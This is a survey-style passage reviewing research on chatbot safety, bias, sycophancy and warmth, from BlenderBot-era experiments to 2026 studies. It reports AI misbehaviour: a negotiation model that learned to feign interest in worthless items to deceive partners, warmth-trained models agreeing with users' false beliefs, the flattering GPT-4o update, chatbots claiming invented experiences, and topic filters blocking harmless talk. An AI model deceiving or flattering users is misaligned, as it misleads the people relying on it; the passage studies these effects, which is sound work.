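A drop in flagged replies can come from different changes in behaviour. If a user writes that women make bad surgeons, a model that has only learned to avoid certain words may agree politely. Other models may decline to discuss it and suggest another topic, or disagree and give a reason. None of these replies would show whether the model treats men and women equally, because that requires comparing what it says to or about each group.

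Most of the experiments on these behaviours date from 2019 to 2022 and used models that are very small by today's standards. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but the studies are unusually open about who wrote the data and what each method changed.

### Removing words and changing the tone

Blocking offensive words during decoding does little to reduce offensive replies. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from producing anything on a list of unsafe words, the share of its replies flagged in Reddit threads fell from 10.0% to 9.1%, and a different list brought it to 7.9%. BlenderBot still produced offensive replies using permitted words.

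Removing toxic text before pre-training works better. The researchers trained new models with 400 million parameters on filtered Reddit data. Dropping every comment that was unsafe, or that answered an unsafe one, removed 30% of the data and cut flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Dropping all comments by frequent offenders removed 70% of the data and cut flagged replies only to 11.1%, probably because many people who are usually civil write the occasional toxic comment. Neither filter made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary chat. But a model trained on very little offensive language has no examples of how to answer it, and it can still copy an insult from a user.

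Xu and colleagues also tried to control the model's tone by conditioning it on labels such as "calm" or "hostile" that a classifier had added to the training replies. In Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 3.8% of replies in the calm style, 16.1% with no style set and 81.4% in the hostile style.

However, the calm style didn't help under deliberate provocation, possibly because a calm reply can still agree with something terrible. People judged 60.0% of the calm model's replies acceptable, compared with 62.2% for the same kind of model with no style set and only 21.1% for the hostile model.

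### Gendered words and equal treatment

*Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) studied gender bias in LIGHT, a collection of dialogues set in a fantasy text-adventure game. Crowdworkers wrote the characters' personas and both sides of the dialogues, playing characters such as a farmer or a witch. Male words such as "king" and "he" made up 73% of the gendered words, compared with 50% in ConvAI2. LIGHT had 258 clearly male characters and 159 clearly female ones, and its personas referred to men nearly three times as often as to women.

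Few of the personas would count as toxic. When three annotators checked every persona for offensive content, at least one of them objected to just over 2%. The annotators raised no objection to several personas that the researchers considered plainly biased, such as an overwhelmed mother of eight who always keeps a happy smile.

A model trained on these dialogues exaggerated the imbalance. Even when the only gendered words in the human reply were female, nearly 78% of the gendered words in the model's replies were male. After one character gave her name as Abigail, the model wrote, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

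The researchers tried three remedies:

- For counterfactual data, a program copied every dialogue that contained gendered words and swapped them, so that "grandmother" became "grandfather". This is cheap, but it produces some ungrammatical sentences and misses words that aren't on the list, including "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT.
- For new conversations, people rewrote existing personas with the gender swapped and invented new characters. Although the instructions asked for diverse characters and warned against stereotypes, the workers still invented three men for every woman, and the researchers discarded the new men. Crowdworkers then wrote 507 new dialogues, about 6% as much text as the original collection, with instructions to assume that men and women are equal in this world.
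- For control tokens, a program labelled each training reply according to whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither. The model learned to follow the label, and the developer could then choose it.

All three methods improved the balance, and combining them worked best. Control tokens alone helped more than the new conversations alone, but this comparison favours control tokens because the researchers gave the model the correct label for each human reply in the test. A classifier flagged 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary model and 13.0% for the people who wrote the dialogues.

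When Dinan and colleagues set the label to "neither" for the human evaluation, evaluators found it significantly harder to guess the speaker's gender and found the conversations just as engaging. When Xu and colleagues applied the same control to BlenderBot, the share of replies flagged in Reddit threads fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, and evaluators found the new version more engaging than the old one in exactly half of the comparisons. The control did not improve replies to provocation, of which 55.6% were acceptable.

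These results show that a developer can change how often a model mentions men and women without making it dull. They are much weaker evidence that the model treats men and women equally. A model could use "he" and "she" equally often but describe only women as doing the cleaning, and neutrally worded replies can also be biased. A more direct test is to change only the person's group in the user's message and compare the replies. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing "he" to "she" turned a model's reply from positive to negative, and writing the message in African American English made the replies more offensive.

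### Changing the subject

The most effective method in *Recipes for Safety* was a filter outside the model. A safety classifier checked both the user's message and BlenderBot's reply. If it flagged either one, the system offered to change the subject to a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. LaMDA's later filter instead chose among replies the model had written.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable under provocation | Preferred to the ordinary version | Changes of subject in normal chat |
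|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.0 | – | – |
| Filter for unsafe language | 87.2 | 45 | 2.6 |
| The same, also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4 | 47 | 0.3 |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3 | 37 | 8.0 |
| Topic filter plus the filter trained on provoked conversations | 96.6 | 51 | 4.8 |
| No filter, but trained to change the subject | 75.6 | 46 | 0.0 |

All figures are percentages. The middle column comes from ACUTE-Eval comparisons of engagingness, and only the 37 is significantly different from 50.

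Training the classifier on provoked conversations made it let fewer unsafe replies through and interrupt ordinary chats far less often. Filtering out whole topics (politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships) was less successful. People clearly disliked the result, and the filter also stopped a lot of harmless talk. When crowdworkers discussed these topics with each other, the safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the examples. The researchers could not explain why the topic filter stopped being a drawback once they combined it with another filter, so the engagingness figures are probably rather noisy.

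The last row of the table shows an attempt to build the filter into the model's weights. Wherever the classifier flagged a training example, the researchers replaced the human reply with the offer to change the subject, then fine-tuned the model as usual. The finished model needs no separate classifier that someone could remove. In Reddit threads, flagged replies dropped from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the model changed the subject 66% of the time. A similar rule removed 30% of the Reddit data in the filtering experiment, so the model was probably changing the subject about twice as often as its training rule required. When the researchers gave these examples less weight, the model changed the subject 29% of the time and 3.3% of its replies were flagged.

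The wording of the refusal mattered too. A version trained to apologize and say it didn't know what to say lost to the ordinary BlenderBot 60% to 40%, a significant difference. The version that proposed a new topic lost only 54% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Disagreeing and giving a reason

Abruptly changing the subject has drawbacks that an engagingness score may not capture. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) object in *ProsocialDialog* that it disrupts the conversation and can exclude harmless talk about gender or race. They built a dataset of 58,137 dialogues in which one speaker says something unethical, prejudiced or dangerous and the other tries to change their mind.

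GPT-3 wrote the difficult speaker's lines, partly so that people would not have to write them. The researchers took situations from existing datasets, such as someone not getting treatment for a sick child, and had GPT-3 turn each one into an opening remark. GPT-3 also drafted a first question from the other speaker and the answer to it, and crowdworkers later revised these lines. From then on, crowdworkers wrote the other speaker's replies. They based each reply on one or two "rules of thumb" that they chose or wrote, such as "You should look out for others". The researchers instructed them to ask questions before confronting, show empathy and suggest something better. Three other workers then checked each dialogue for incoherent or harsh replies.

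The researchers used the crowdworkers' side to fine-tune a model called Prost, which had been pre-trained on Reddit. They added six collections of conversations between people, including PersonaChat and Empathetic Dialogues, because a model trained only on corrections might find fault with everything. One version of Prost writes only a reply. Another first writes a rule $r$ and then a reply $u$ to the conversation $c$, so that

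$$p_\theta(r, u \mid c) = p_\theta(r \mid c)\; p_\theta(u \mid c, r).$$

The second factor means that the reply depends on the rule, so a developer can also supply a different rule.

Human raters compared replies to 400 test conversations. Writing out the rule made only a small difference. Raters found the version with rules more prosocial (better at encouraging considerate behaviour) 17% of the time and the version without rules more prosocial 13% of the time, with ties in the rest. They found Prost with rules more prosocial than Instruct GPT-3, an early model trained to follow instructions, by 52% to 12%, and more engaged by 42% to 21%. Prost had the advantage of training on dialogues of this kind, while Instruct GPT-3 had only a prompt. The raters were also not taking part in the conversations, and a person who has just been told off might find Prost less appealing.

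Kim and colleagues then had the models reply to human-written offensive Reddit threads from Baheti and colleagues' collection, and used classifiers to evaluate the replies.

| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive | Contains a toxic phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 13.8 | 6.6 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| BlenderBot | 24.2 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3 | 18.6 | 11.2 | 41.0 | 26.6 |
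| Instruct GPT-3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Prost, reply only | 7.3 | 14.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Prost, rule and reply | 4.6 | 38.7 | 19.3 | 13.3 |

All figures are percentages of replies. Replies that neither agree nor disagree are neutral.

BlenderBot 2 and Instruct GPT-3 rarely agreed with offensive comments, mostly because 95% and 90% of their replies, respectively, were neutral. Kim and colleagues argue that a neutral reply to a hateful comment can look like acceptance. Prost with rules disagreed far more than any other model, though more than half of its replies were still neutral.

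The classifier also rated the version with rules three times as offensive as the version without them. The researchers think this is mostly the classifier's mistake. A reply such as "It's not right to think gays are animals" repeats an insult to reject it, and classifiers handle negation badly. The researchers found negations in 88% of the replies from the version with rules and 72% from the one without. This evidence is indirect, but the explanation is plausible. A developer who chose the model with the fewest replies flagged as offensive would pick Instruct GPT-3 and could reject the model most willing to object.

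Rules can also influence a model without changing its weights. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model, Canary, to read a conversation, predict how much caution it needs and write the relevant rules. When they added these rules to GPT-3's prompt, raters preferred its replies for prosociality two to three times as often as those it gave without the rules. With the rules, GPT-3 did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3, which had much more training. But Canary is far from reliable. Its best version labelled the need for caution correctly 77% of the time, and it sometimes wrote irrelevant rules or flagged harmless remarks as worrying.

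### Writing rules about the model's own replies

Canary's rules are about what the user has said, whereas *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) collects rules about what chatbots say. Three open models, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, answered questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. For each of 38,000 question-and-answer pairs, three crowdworkers independently wrote a rule that the answer followed or broke. They also estimated how many people worldwide would agree with the rule and how serious it would be to break it, and wrote their own answer that was consistent with the rule or neutral.

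The rules for a single answer can contradict each other. In one example, someone asks the chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and the chatbot says it does, to relax. One rule for this answer is "It is bad to use harmful substances" and another is "It's okay to try recreational drugs".

Ziems and colleagues trained models to write a rule that applies to a given question and answer. They did not use the improved answers to train a chatbot. Human raters gave the best models' rules about 4.0 out of 5 for relevance, the same as rules written by people. They also report that their best model wrote irrelevant rules nearly 28% of the time. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because nearly all the remaining rules would need a perfect score to bring the average to 4.0. The figures may come from different decoding settings.

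A model that can state the rule behind a reply may still write replies that break it. Its most obvious use is to help another system filter or rank replies. Its advantage over an ordinary safety classifier is that it gives a reason people can dispute.

### Accepting criticism

In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) trained a model to respond after a chatbot has said something offensive. Early chatbots handled this badly. For example, when someone objected that it was sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, BlenderBot answered, "It's not sexist. It's biological." Changing the subject avoids an argument but ignores the person's complaint.

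The researchers began with four-message excerpts from Xu and colleagues' provoked conversations. Each excerpt ended with an unsafe message from either the person or the chatbot. One crowdworker wrote an objection to it, and another wrote a polite reply accepting the objection. The collection has 7,881 dialogues. The researchers fine-tuned BlenderBot on these dialogues and gave equal weight to Blended Skill Talk so that the model would keep its ordinary conversational skills.

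After this training, BlenderBot apologised in about 90% of its replies to criticism, compared with 19% before. In 83% of comparisons, raters thought its replies were more likely to lead to a civil conversation than the ordinary model's. They rated its replies about level with the crowdworkers' on this measure. They did not find it less engaging than the ordinary model, preferring it in 61% of comparisons after criticism and 55% in ordinary chat, though neither difference was significant.

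Much of the improvement consists of a few stock sentences. Five of them account for 85% of the model's replies to criticism, and the most common includes the words "thanks for letting me know, I will reflect on that". But Ung and colleagues point out that the criticism doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would go on making the same offensive remark after promising not to.

The model can also apologise when nobody has criticised it. In one chat about voting, the model mentioned that American women couldn't vote until 1920, the user exclaimed that this was sexist, and the model said sorry. An earlier version was much worse. In its training data, ordinary chats came with personas and criticism dialogues didn't, so the model could treat a missing persona as a sign that it should apologise. It used the word "sorry" in 25% of ordinary replies, and the word fitted the conversation in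 only 40% of those cases. Removing the personas from the ordinary chats reduced the share of ordinary replies containing "sorry" to 6%.

### Whose norms

All of these datasets can be criticized because a small group of American crowdworkers decided what counts as considerate. Kim and colleagues report that almost all of their workers lived in the United States and that most were white and leaned liberal. A quarter of the workers who wrote rules for Ziems and colleagues leaned conservative. Xu and colleagues included examples in their test only when several judges agreed, and they acknowledge that this may miss remarks that offend a minority.

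One way to handle disagreement among workers is to keep it in the data. Kim and colleagues published each worker's safety label separately and used graded categories such as "possibly needs caution" instead of a majority vote. This helps researchers study the disagreement, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should say when people disagree, and the workers still took a side in the replies they wrote.

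Ziems and colleagues say their rules describe how some people might judge a reply and are not moral advice. That is a fair defence of a collection with contradictory rules, but it is weaker once someone uses the rules to decide which replies a user sees. The ratings of how widely people share each rule are also unreliable. When other workers rated the same rules, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.17 with the original ones, and all the raters were in the United States, guessing about the whole world.

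A more practical answer is to make the norms replaceable. Kim and colleagues kept Canary separate from Prost so that a developer could update the rules for another culture without retraining the chatbot. Someone still has to choose the new rules, and the researchers leave the question of how people react to rules that conflict with their own values to future work. Ung and colleagues hope chatbots will eventually learn each user's limits from that person's objections. This would suit people who differ over swearing or dark jokes, but it would work less well for a user who enjoys cruelty towards others, because the people it harms aren't in the conversation to object.

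Developers also can't easily avoid the objection by teaching no norms. A model trained only on Reddit already learns the norms of Reddit's users, and keeping a chatbot neutral about everything is still a choice about how it should answer a bigot. The objection is therefore a better reason to document and vary the norms than to leave them out.

Recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in assistants newer than these early chatbots. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tested three assistants, since superseded, against norms from many countries. The researchers generated 40 prompts for each norm, including some meant to lead the assistant to break it, and used another AI model to judge the replies. When the prompt didn't name a country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms for behaviour between people in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. Naming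 the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16% but raised Claude's to 7%. All three followed the norms of Western countries such as the United States and Sweden better than those of China and South Korea. The researchers have yet to check the AI judge against human experts, and they did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so any stage of training could have caused these results.

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, used advice from a popular Danish radio programme rather than from American crowdworkers. They took 3,023 personal dilemmas that listeners had sent in and a panel of guests, usually three, had discussed. In one, a woman keeps finding out that her partner has been seeing his former girlfriend without telling her. The researchers asked six models for advice and used one of them, Gemma 3, to match the models' advice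 with the panel's. They measured how much advice the models and the panel had in common, and how often the two took the same side on an action both mentioned.

Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, agreed with the panel more than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash or a model from a Danish company did. Agreement was higher on some topics, such as quarrels between neighbours, than on others. The panel is an imperfect standard for Danish norms, because the producers may prefer entertaining dilemmas and guests may avoid controversial opinions on air.

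## Where engagingness and human values conflict

In the invented exchange about the scraped car, Sam tells Dana, "I'd be furious too", and mentions fixing up old cars. Both remarks make the reply more pleasant to read, and they are good conversation between friends. If a chatbot made them, the one about the cars would be false and the fury doubtful. Friends also soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other, often to protect the friendship. These habits do more harm in an adviser, and a model fine-tuned to reproduce enjoyable conversations may learn them along with the warmth.

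### Claims that only a person can make

BlenderBot tended to claim the same experiences and tastes as the person it was talking to. If a user mentioned having a dog, it would often say that it had one too and loved walking it. It also claimed to like the same bands. Roller and colleagues saw this even in the conversations they had picked to show the model at its best. They acknowledge that such agreement can be engaging, and evaluators who saw one conversation at a time couldn't notice that the model claimed different pets with different users.

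In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such claims are. They took about 100 two-message excerpts from each of nine sources and asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully say the second message. Crowdworkers who imagined a humanoid robot gave similar answers to those who imagined a chatbot on a phone.

| Source of the message | Who wrote it | Impossible for a machine |
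|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat personas, one sentence at a time | People | about 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat | People | about 30 |
| Reddit | People | about 20 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, the wizard's side | People | about 14 |
| Empathetic Dialogues, the listener's side | People | about 10 |
| Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | People | almost none |
| BlenderBot, talking to people | Model | about 33 |

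All figures are percentages. With 100 excerpts per source, differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance. The crowdworkers were also not very sure of their reasons, and Gros and colleagues found 80 of the 215 explanations for low ratings unclear.

Personas are an obvious source of false claims. If half of all persona sentences could not be true of a machine, and BlenderBot receives two at random, about three-quarters of its personas contain at least one false claim. The listener's side of Empathetic Dialogues contains far fewer such claims, probably because listeners mostly ask about someone else's life. A developer can therefore get some of the warmth of human conversation without the invented biography by training the model to imitate listeners. False claims matter less in an app where users have asked to talk to a fictional character.

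Models copy their partners' words as well, and do so more than people do. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this for a word $t$ as

$$P(\text{reply contains } t \mid \text{message contains } t) - P(\text{reply contains } t),$$

which is above zero when a speaker uses a word more often after the other person has used it. For common nouns in English, ChatGPT scored 0.44 towards its users in WildChat, while the users scored 0.14 towards ChatGPT. People talking to people scored between 0.10 and 0.13. Part of the gap may come from length, because the WildChat exchanges contain about ten times as many tokens as those in the human technical-support chats, which leaves more room to repeat a noun. Blevins also didn't test whether pre-training or later training causes the copying. Still, the result makes it harder to blame a model's eagerness to match its users entirely on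 the people it learned from.

### An early case of learned deception

A negotiation experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead even when the people in its training data are mostly honest. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 typed negotiations between crowdworkers for *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth different amounts to each person, and neither could see the other's values.

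The researchers first trained a model to imitate these negotiations. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points out of 10 against people, who averaged 5.8. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which it bargained with a copy of the imitation model and learned to repeat whatever earned more points. They also had it simulate how the negotiation might end after each of several possible messages and send the message with the highest expected score.

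The resulting model sometimes asked for items that were worthless to it and later "compromised" by giving them up. In one negotiation, only the two hats had any value to the model. It first demanded everything except the ball, then conceded the books and took the hats for a full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues call this deception, though a demand for everything could also be greed. They don't report how often it happened. They explain that imitation alone would rarely produce it because people had generally been honest, so the imitation model gave deceptive messages a low probability even though they could earn a high reward.

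The fully trained model's tougher tactics didn't raise its average score against people. It reached a deal with them only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained only to imitate people, because many people preferred no deal to giving in. With these failures counted as zero, it averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation model. It had learned its tactics against a partner that gave in more readily than people do.

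### Training models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the most careful test of how warmth affects accuracy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The training data came from 1,617 donated conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and facts. Because AI models wrote the replies, the experiment tests the effect of warmth, not the effect of training on human conversation.

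The rewriting prompt appears in a preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers used it to request replies that sounded like the user's closest friend, reassured the user and validated their feelings. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five assistant models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

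They then asked each model questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, with increases from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
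|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

All figures are percentage points, averaged over models and tasks. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages, so it probably applies to particular models under the harder conditions. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm model said it was sorry they felt down and agreed that the Earth was flat.

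Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- General damage from fine-tuning would have lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Those scores hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- The warm replies were shorter, which could have left out correct information. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 7.0 points of error.
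- Any change of style might have had the same effect. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently below those of the warm models.

The researchers checked only 50 of the warm replies by hand, so GPT-4o could have introduced mistakes into the rest. But according to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual mistakes would have carried over, yet the cold models stayed accurate. It seems more likely that the warm models learned to validate people's feelings and began to validate their beliefs too. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

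It is less clear that warmth must have this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and accommodation occur together in the human text that models learn from, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training also made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ibrahim's team had seen no such weakening, perhaps because their test used plainer requests. Cheung and Yang made the models less vulnerable with a similar approach to the one Ibrahim's team suggested. They rewrote users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. This suggests that part of the problem comes from training data, like BlenderBot's, in which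 only pleasant people get pleasant replies.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

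OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes favoured agreeable replies in their ratings. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separates the effects. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

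The tests before release had mostly gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process didn't test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

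Here the training signal came from people's ratings of a model's replies, so replacing human conversations with human ratings doesn't remove the conflict between engagingness and human values. Someone who has just received praise for a bad plan may sincerely rate the reply as good because they haven't yet found out that the plan is bad.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Ratings given straight after a chat are also poor predictors of how people will feel after weeks of use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a Llama model that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

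The researchers made these versions by changing the model's internal activity instead of its weights. They found a direction $v$ that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and added it to the activity $h$ as the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the model more sociable, a negative one makes it colder, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

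Over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but no more helpful. The advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the cold ones more so. Attachment grew meanwhile. People were 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking models ended, and more inclined to seek out AI companionship. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the model more while liking it less. The evidence for that figure is fairly weak (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

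Engagingness and attachment both peaked at a sociability setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ and fell at the maximum of 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.3 without any steering.

After four weeks, there was no measurable difference in emotional health or loneliness between people who had used sociable chatbots and people who had used cold ones. We can't tell from this whether either kind is better than no chatbot. People who had chatted only once served as a separate comparison group, but the researchers hadn't assigned them to it at random.

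Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. People who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The team's preregistered questions, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic, not time spent. "Heavy" use is also relative, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest 28.

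The team assigned the chatbot's style at random, and the results don't show that warmth is simply harmful. At the same amount of daily use, people whose chatbot had an expressive, emotionally engaging voice were less dependent on it and slightly less lonely than people who used text, though these advantages faded with longer use. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the engaging voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and adjusting for time removes any effect the voice had by keeping people talking.

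### What warmth is good for

A system can help people only if they are willing to use it and tell it what is wrong. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt much better understood by the sociable models (by 10 points), were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with them (2.5 points) and were in a better mood straight after talking to them. Participants could choose to say goodbye to the model at the end, and 15.8% of those who did so with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

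Fang and colleagues had an AI model label ChatGPT's behaviour and found a similar trade-off. The neutral, professional voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, and the engaging voice in 8.3%. But the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14.2% of its messages, compared with 3.2% for the text version.

These are good reasons not to make every assistant cold, but none of the studies shows that people got better help because they felt comfortable. Disclosure is useful only if the model responds to it sensibly. Warm models made the most extra errors when users said they were sad, which is also when warmth seems most valuable. Personal disclosures also create a privacy risk.

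LaMDA's developers tried to keep the good part of engagingness by rewarding interesting replies rather than replies that kept people chatting. This distinction is right in principle. The Chai experiments showed that the replies that prolong a conversation the most are not the ones that bring people back, and the steering trial found that people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less.

A moderately sociable model was the most engaging and also caused the most attachment, so selecting for enjoyable replies could unintentionally select for attachment. A rater who labels one reply can't detect a pattern that takes weeks to develop. Interesting replies also aren't necessarily honest, since an invented story about a dog can arouse as much curiosity as a true one. Engagingness labels therefore need to be supplemented with separate tests of accuracy and agreement, and some measure of how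 users feel after a month.

### Resembling people and acting on their values

Developers sometimes treat "human-like" and "aligned with human values" as the same goal. The largest measurement of how human-like models are uses Psych-201, a collection of records from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions and questions as the participants, then measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Fine-tuning computes its loss from the same measure, log-probability.

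Pre-trained models fitted people's choices better than the assistants built from them in almost every comparison. The drop in fit was small for models trained to follow instructions, at 0.11 standard deviations on average, and slightly larger for models trained to reason (0.14). In the Qwen family, it has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pre-trained versions keep getting better at predicting people. The assistants' top choices also matched people's less often than the pre-trained models' did, so the drop can't be explained simply by assistants being more certain and missing the randomness in human behaviour.

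Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier, smaller version of the collection, improved in fit by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on tasks it had not trained on. The effect of further training therefore depends on its target. But Centaur learned from choices in experiments rather than conversations, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning on human chat would work as well.

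A persona can make a model sound like a particular character without making it choose as such a person would. When Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, education, questionnaire answers and other details, the models' predictions of that participant's choices barely changed.

A good imitation of people can be a bad assistant. In one example from the collection, participants had to judge whether strings of letters were English words, and one pressed the key for "not a word" on seeing "seaplane". A model of human behaviour should give such mistakes a realistic probability, but an assistant should say that "seaplane" is a word. Binz and colleagues use "alignment" only for similarity to human behaviour, and distinguish it from following human preferences and values.

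People often act against their own moral values. They value honesty but tell white lies, and many who think cruelty is wrong still laugh along with it. Baheti and colleagues found that Reddit users often agree with offensive comments, and a model that imitated those users perfectly would agree just as often. People's values are partly the standards by which they criticise their own behaviour, and a record of that behaviour leaves those standards out. Annotations such as social norms can supply some of them, provided the annotators judge a reply by more than how pleasant it was to receive.

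## Testing whether more than style has changed

A model that has learned to sound considerate may take the same positions as before and only phrase them differently. According to the well-known superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning can't do much more than that. On this view, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The pre-trained model would already be able to write a good answer, along with many bad ones, and fine-tuning would teach it which kind to write.

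The hypothesis is about knowledge, abilities and format, and doesn't mention values. Because of the word "alignment", readers could easily take it to mean that fine-tuning leaves values unchanged too. Most of the evidence for and against it concerns abilities, and much less concerns values.

### A thousand examples

The LIMA team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies. It took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. Team members wrote another 200, and the last 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. People wrote nearly all of it, but none of it was conversation. The team wanted every reply to sound like a helpful assistant, so it dropped Stack Exchange answers containing "I" or "my". That filter also removed many sentences in which people stated their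 own views.

Crowdworkers then compared replies to 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's replies at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. In ten live chats, 45.2% of LIMA's replies were excellent and 15 out of 42 failed. The team then added only 30 dialogues to the training data, ten of its own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads. The share of excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and 1 out of 46 failed. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse from nothing, so the pre-trained model probably had most of the ability already.

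LIMA offers much less evidence about values. Only 13 training examples paired a toxic or malicious request with a reply that at least partly refused it. The fine-tuned model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It told a user who wanted to break up a colleague's relationship that this was unethical. When another user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an allergy drug and gave guidelines for using it. Without the same test on the pre-trained model, these results don't show how much the 13 examples contributed.

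### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change in a fine-tuned model's replies. They had the model write a reply, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they gave the pre-trained version the same question and the reply so far, then checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice.

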